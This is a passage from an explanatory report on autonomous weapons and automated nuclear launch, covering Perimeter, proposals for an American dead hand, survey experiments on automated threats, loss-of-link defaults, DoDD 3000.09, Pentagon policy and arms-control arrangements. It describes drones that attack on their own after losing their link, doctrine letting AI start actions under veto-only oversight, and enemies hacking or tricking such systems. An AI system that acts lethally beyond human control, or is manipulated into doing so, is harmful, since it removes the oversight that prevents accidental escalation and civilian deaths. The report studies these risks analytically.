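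The formula for a crew deciding whether to fire shows how large this effect might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader rates the loss from retaliating against an imaginary attack at 1,000 and the loss from failing to answer a real one at 250. He should launch if he is more than 80% sure the attack is real (1,000/1,250). If Perimeter would preserve nine-tenths of the retaliation, the loss from failing to answer a real attack falls to 25, and his threshold rises to about 98%. Perimeter would also not have reacted to Petrov's alarm, because the reflected sunlight that caused it did not shake the ground or raise radiation levels.

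The benefit depends on the leader trusting the system, and he has to weigh that benefit against a new danger. Suppose a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis. All the sensors would have responded, and the blast might also have cut the link to the leaders. As with the B-52 over Thule, a single accident would have produced several signs of an attack. The officers in the bunker would then have been the last safeguard, unable to reach anyone by telephone and with good reason to believe that their country was under attack.

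The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its main purpose was to deter the United States, since a threat can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. Secrecy fits better with Yarynich's explanation that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, because only they had to know about it. Some form of Perimeter may still be in use. In August 2025, after the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded online to the system by its nickname, "Dead Hand", President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response.

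### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence specialists, have argued since 2019 that the United States needs a dead hand of its own, a system that could launch nuclear retaliation without the president's order. They say hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might destroy the American command system before the president could give an order, or rush him into a bad one. If retaliation did not depend on the president surviving and deciding in time, an enemy would gain less by striking first, which would make a crisis more stable.

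The safety of an automated launch system depends largely on what triggers it. If it launched on warning, no one could overrule it when a false attack appeared, as one did on NORAD's displays in 1979. If it waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, it would avoid most false alarms. The president would have no more time to decide, but running out of time would matter less because the system could still retaliate.

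Even the safer version addresses a fairly narrow problem. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy can't easily find, so a surprise attack could more easily kill the people who give the order than destroy the weapons. A government can prepare for that by protecting its communications and the president's successors, or by predelegating authority to commanders, as Eisenhower did. Predelegation has its own risks, but a general can notice that the evidence is odd. The case for a dead hand would be stronger if AI made submarines easy to find, a possibility ChinaTalk's guests also discuss.

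The other replies concern reliability. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. They cite the automated flight-control software behind fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Boeing could at least correct its software afterward. Almost no real data on nuclear war exists, so engineers would have to train and test an automated launch system on invented attacks. Hackers could also try to set the system off, or to disable it just before a first strike.

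Horowitz and colleagues expected the states most willing to accept such risks to be those that doubt their forces could survive a first strike. A country with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy fits that description better than the United States does.

### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant for defence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a state could also use automation to attack a neighbour and keep other states from helping the victim. Even when a leader makes what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, a person still has to decide to launch, and the other side may doubt that anyone would. The consequences don't affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to account for them, so a leader who hands it the decision might be more convincing.

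Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

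| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | Same direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

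In the first study, 20% strongly opposed defying an automated threat, compared with 11% for an ordinary one. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin in either version. Participants in that study were also told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study left this out because a real system might allow a person to override it. In that study, the effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

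The MPs' answers are the most important and the hardest to interpret. The MPs did not think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, but fewer of them wanted to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The difference was only about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP also read both versions, so some may have answered differently because the contrast was obvious. The experiment is decent evidence that automation can make a threat somewhat more effective, but not that it would determine the outcome of a crisis.

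A leader should be afraid of automating his own nuclear launches, even though a nine-point gain might tempt him and the first study found no sign that automation made the British public keener on military spending or on keeping their own nuclear weapons. If a person controls the weapons and NATO calls the leader's bluff, he can still back down, but a system that is really on will launch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he values success at 50 and nuclear war at minus 1,000. A nine-point better chance of success is worth 4.5, so he should accept no more than an extra 0.45% risk of war. With more than four in ten Britons in favour of defying him, the risk would be far higher than that.

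A leader would do better to announce an automated launch system and leave it switched off. Other governments would suspect a bluff, but in the experiment intelligence agencies confirmed the claim, which removed that doubt. In a real crisis they probably could not do so, and the effect might be smaller. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even an uncertain claim could work if the other side thinks it might be true. The danger then is that a leader whose bluff is failing will switch the system on to prove that he meant it.

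### What Biden and Xi said

In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't require either side to report or prove anything. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

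The statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than the American policy behind it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk quotes, the United States promised to keep people involved (a "human in the loop") in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. "Informing" could include assessment and advice, and "executing" could include transmission and launch. Britain and France adopted versions of this policy later that year, while Russia has made no such pledge.

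The Americans did not want to keep AI out of nuclear warning systems. Chris McGuire, a former official who proposed the American commitment in 2021, calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection. He thinks only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. A wider ban would also be hard to verify, since both countries keep their military use of AI secret.

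The statement would prevent a fully automatic launch if both governments kept to it. It would arguably permit Perimeter, because an officer in a bunker still decides. It would also let a president order a launch based on an AI assessment that nobody had checked. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have not agreed on what it means or who would be accountable for breaking it.

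By November 2026, American practice was moving toward what McGuire wanted. Agahi writes that people still interpret the warnings, while the Pentagon looks for more ways to use AI in the steps before that. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

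Such software could help an officer who has too much to read in too little time. But in 1979 officers caught the false alarm because the sensors contradicted the computer. If a program merges all the sources into one assessment before anyone sees them, the officer may miss such a disagreement. The designers could avoid this by displaying each sensor's reading beside the combined result, though the officer would then have more to look at.

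## Which rules and agreements could limit accidental escalation?

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only nuclear weapons, but most of the machines that could fire by mistake in a crisis carry ordinary guns and missiles. Governments can restrict what a single weapon may do, decide which weapons their own forces may use, and agree with other states on how their forces behave when they meet. Most of these restrictions have military drawbacks.

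### Limits on area, time and target

An autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes if it meets fewer harmless ships and aircraft. Suppose one drone is allowed to attack anything it classifies as hostile in a square of sea 50 miles across for ten hours. Another drone, with the same software, is allowed to attack only in a 10-mile square for two hours. The second drone covers 1/25 of the area for a fifth of the time, so if harmless traffic is equally dense everywhere, it makes roughly 1/125 as many mistaken attacks. A commander can also check beforehand whether a ferry is due in a small area.

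Limits on the types of target a system may attack address misclassification, as when a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have, might have excluded the Tornado, but they might also have let through a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought. Limits on the area where a system may fire have a similar weakness, since an enemy who discovers the boundary can wait just outside it.

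A force also needs different settings for peace, crisis and war, because the same alarm is much more likely to indicate a real threat in war than in peace. The crisis setting is the hardest to choose because commanders expect an attack, but most of the traffic may still be as harmless as it was a month earlier.

A looser setting is most dangerous when another decision triggers it automatically, as when the move to DEFCON 3 in October 1962 put nuclear missiles on American interceptors. A government could avoid this by requiring a separate decision for every change of setting and having each change lapse after a day unless a senior commander renews it. This would put forces at greater risk if they were attacked by surprise while their weapons were still on the peacetime setting.

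### A patrol boat that loses its link

Designers must also decide what an uncrewed weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat is in a disputed strait during a crisis. An operator ashore watches through its cameras and must approve any shot. An unknown craft six nautical miles away turns towards the boat at 30 knots, so it will arrive in 12 minutes. Four minutes later, the operator loses the link to the boat.

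The software could treat the dead link as a sign of attack, since an attacker might well jam it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of craft that approach like this are attackers, that attackers jam the link 80% of the time, and that it fails by chance in 2% of harmless approaches. In 10,000 approaches, the link would fail during 160 attacks and 196 harmless approaches, so a dead link raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 45%. But if the other side has been jamming the whole strait all week, the link fails no matter who is approaching, and the probability stays at 2%. A program that always used the first set of numbers would still calculate 45%.

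Whether a 45% chance that the craft is hostile justifies firing depends on what the boat is protecting. If losing the boat is counted as equal to three deaths and carries a 0.1% chance of a war that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss from failing to fire on a hostile craft is equivalent to 103 deaths. If the craft is actually a fishing boat with six people aboard, and killing them carries a 1% chance of the same war, the expected loss from firing is 1,006 deaths. Firing is therefore justified only when the chance that the craft is hostile exceeds 1,006/1,109, or 91%, so at 45% the boat should hold fire.

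In the remaining eight minutes, the ship could still turn away, broadcast a warning, show lights to signal to other ships that it has lost its link, and head for water where the link works. If the craft follows it through several turns, as the Libyan fighters did in 1989, an attack is more likely.

The calculation changes if the same boat approaches a frigate with a crew of 150. If the frigate lets an attacker through, it may sink, and its sinking would carry a 1% risk of war. The expected loss from a missed engagement is then about 1,150 lives, and the threshold for firing falls to 47%, so one more suspicious sign would justify firing. Holding fire by default now endangers 150 sailors, and an enemy who knows about the default can exploit it by jamming the link.

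The navy could give the frigate's captain a short-range link to the boat that is harder to jam, or rely on the frigate's own weapons for the last few miles. Both options cost money and leave some risk, but they seem better than letting the boat decide alone in a crisis, because people on the frigate can see whether the approaching craft is hauling in nets.

Heavy jamming in a war gives armies a strong reason to choose the opposite default. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones lost their link, then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found a computer but apparently no antenna. According to Outlook India's *Who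 Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), people had directed the drone to the gas station, and its software seems to have picked the exact target, probably propane tanks.

A drone with no antenna is immune to jamming, but its operators can't recall it. The inability to recall it is a bigger problem for a president who has just agreed to a ceasefire than for a general in the middle of a war.

### Testing updates and learning from near misses

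An update can introduce a flaw into every copy of a program at once. To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears once in 1,000 rounds, like the one in the earlier illustration, testers would need to run about 3,000 rounds. If the software changed every month, they would have to run about 100 rounds a day for as long as the updates continued. Simulation makes this practical, but it can test the software only in the conditions at sea that somebody thought to include.

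Testing gives less assurance for weapons that keep learning after they enter service, because the program in the field is no longer the one that passed the test. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an enemy could use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort the data these weapons learn from. A force could instead collect new data centrally, retrain the program and test it before sending it out, but its weapons would then adapt more slowly than an enemy who changes his jamming every week.

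Near misses can also reveal flaws, if crews aren't too afraid of blame to report them. Civil aviation offers a model. Since the 1970s, American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish pilots.

Independent investigators could examine military near misses with little loss of fighting strength, though they would have to keep any list of weapon failures secret from enemies who could exploit it. They would also need the power to force action, since the US Army did not fix Patriot's known identification problems before the 2003 war.

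### What directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. Other parts are more concrete:

- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator before continuing.
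- Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work.
- Operators need clear ways to switch functions on and off, and honest feedback on what the system is doing.

A Pentagon directive generally requires autonomous weapons to get approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

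The directive allows for the trade-off between false and missed engagements. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and says that a weapon that never fires would not meet this standard.

Its exemptions matter a great deal for accidental escalation. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption covers systems much like Patriot, which has one of the best-documented records of false engagements. These systems still have to pass ordinary testing and approval. They are exempt for a good reason, since they save lives and often have only seconds to work, but as a result senior officials examine new kinds of weapon more closely than a kind that has already killed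 allied pilots.

A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, such as the patrol boat in the strait. Once the boat loses its link, it has no supervisor. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing their own targets when communications failed. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but it counts any weapon with a mode for choosing its own targets as autonomous, so a boat designed to fire without its link would probably need the full review.

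The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver in a crisis, which is also when an untested weapon could do the most harm.

The directive covers only weapons, so it would not have applied to the chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a revised version should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close part of the gap, but a chatbot that answers questions about a manifest would probably still not be covered.

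### The Pentagon's case for speed

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon made rapid adoption the priority and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfect systems. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard methods of testing them. The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

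Part of the argument for speed, according to the memorandum, is that America's competitors are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The military's revised targeting doctrine, which the Joint Staff approved in April, suggests that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, adds that under the doctrine AI would start actions while people monitor them. Operators could then veto an action but would no longer have to approve it first. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are consistent if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes the future.

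Delaying approval of a counter-drone system is also risky, because drones can kill soldiers in the meantime. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This should save time, but somebody has to judge whether a change is material before running the tests that might show it. Another Pentagon rule from that month is more cautious and requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

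Hegseth's argument is strong for defences against small drones, where delay can lead to deaths and a mistaken shot usually destroys a machine. It is much weaker for weapons that might fire on another power's ships before a war has begun, because a few weeks' delay seldom matters there and a single mistaken attack could have enormous consequences.

A week after the president's order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. He feared attacks on American and allied troops. He also said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might do the same to start a fight between two other states.

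A Senate committee has proposed putting many of the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would require manual fail-safes, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers.

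Hegseth plans to combine the military's scattered drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that creating it requires legislation. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it himself, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress.

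The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. A single headquarters could also set one safety standard and collect reports of near misses from every service. But if it buys the same software for every service, one flaw could affect them all.

### Why the 1972 agreement doesn't fit uncrewed craft

A navy can follow all of its own rules and still be frightened by what another navy does. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and pointed weapons at each other. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to reduce the danger. It doesn't limit the size of either navy or stop one from watching the other. It sets rules of conduct:

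- Ships must keep clear enough to avoid a collision, including when they are spying on each other.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
- Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are doing.
- The navies exchange information about incidents and meet every year to discuss them.

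The agreement removes some of the signs that a captain could mistake for hostile intent. If crews no longer point missile launchers at him as a joke, he should see far fewer false signs, though he has more reason to worry when a crew does point one. Each navy gives up little beyond the chance to intimidate the other.

Serious incidents became less common after the 1972 agreement, but relations between the superpowers were also improving, so the decline can't be attributed to the agreement alone. It did not stop the Soviet navy from simulating attacks on the American fleet during the Middle East war in October 1973, though officers could complain about such behaviour afterwards at the annual meeting.

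The agreement fits uncrewed craft badly, partly because of its definitions. It describes a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and it covers only manned aircraft. According to War on the Rocks, the Russian pilot who struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Changing the definitions would be easier than making software follow the rules. The agreement requires pilots to use the greatest caution near ships but leaves the distance to their judgement, whereas a program needs a specific distance. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes the broader problem with an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Unlike an officer, a program can't work out what that order means in a situation commanders never imagined.

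### A successor for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have both argued for an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. An article in War on the Rocks proposes measures that the United States and China could adopt. The two countries would extend their existing agreements to uncrewed craft, agree on standard signals, and consider zones that armed uncrewed systems may not enter. They would also keep nuclear weapons off these systems and create a way to show that one is out of control.

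The last idea has a precedent in the international collision rules. A ship that can't manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other, and other ships keep out of its way. If the patrol boat in the strait could show an agreed signal for a lost link, an approaching captain would know why it wasn't answering him. But he would also know that nobody was watching it, which might tempt him to seize it. And a navy could switch on the signal before a deliberate attack and later blame a malfunction. The signal would therefore work best on boats that can't fire without their link. A captain who trusted that design would have no reason to fear the boat's weapons, though he couldn't verify the design from outside.

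A forbidden zone is easier to enforce because crews on other ships can see which boats enter it. They may not be able to tell, though, whether a boat is armed or whether a person is steering it.

In scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks, such measures seemed likely to be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. They would be most useful earlier, in preventing the collisions and misunderstandings that make a crisis more likely. The United States could also adopt some of them alone. If American boats always signalled a lost link, Chinese crews would have one less thing to misread, even if China did not do the same.

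### The Political Declaration, the UN talks and the incident channel

Three more recent arrangements deal with military AI more directly, but none of them yet has the practical rules of the 1972 agreement:

| Arrangement | What it binds states to do | Who is outside it | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Follow rules of conduct for warships and crewed aircraft | Every state except the United States and Russia, though some have similar agreements | Yes, crews can see and film a violation |
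| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nothing in law; states promise testing, training and safeguards | China and Russia, among others | Hardly, because testing is secret |
| UN talks | Nothing yet; states have until 2028 to draft an instrument | States that haven't joined the convention | Not settled |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | No legal duty that either side has made public | All other states | Each side can see whether the other answers |

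The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Much of it resembles directive 3000.09. States should train their personnel, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises address the right failures and may help an army that wants to be careful but doesn't know where to start. They would help much less in a Taiwan Strait crisis, because only one of the two main forces there has accepted them.

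The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and include all the major military powers, which makes agreement much harder. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Before the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, but the proposal failed.

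Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier.

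The draft had already weakened in September. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article that summarises Washington Post reporting, says American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours removing provisions on the last day of talks. They took out requirements that AI systems behave predictably and reliably, and that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The Pentagon's own directive requires autonomous weapons to function as anticipated, but a government can want a standard for its own forces without wanting other states to hold it to that standard.

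Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the states that object. It might protect civilians by making some weapons disreputable, but it would not bind the navies most likely to meet in a serious crisis. The talks also focus on the law of armed conflict, which covers only part of the danger. An autonomous weapon could comply with that law and still start a war by attacking a warship that looked hostile. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would also help limit escalation, if states could agree on how to measure predictability. Outsiders would still find compliance very hard to check, because they can't see a weapon's software and a government can change it overnight.

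Countries can set up a channel for communicating about incidents without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. Axios reported that the United States announced one with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. If it covers military systems, an American officer could use it to say that a drone heading for a Chinese ship has lost contact with its operator and that nobody ordered an attack. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in a similar way after the attack on the *Maddox* in 1964.

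The channel would barely reduce military effectiveness, but it works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An officer who does answer must also decide whether to believe the message. The records of target selection in the Senate's draft could help. If the American side could quickly share what the drone's sensors had shown and when the link failed, its explanation would be easier to believe, although this would reveal something about how the weapon works.
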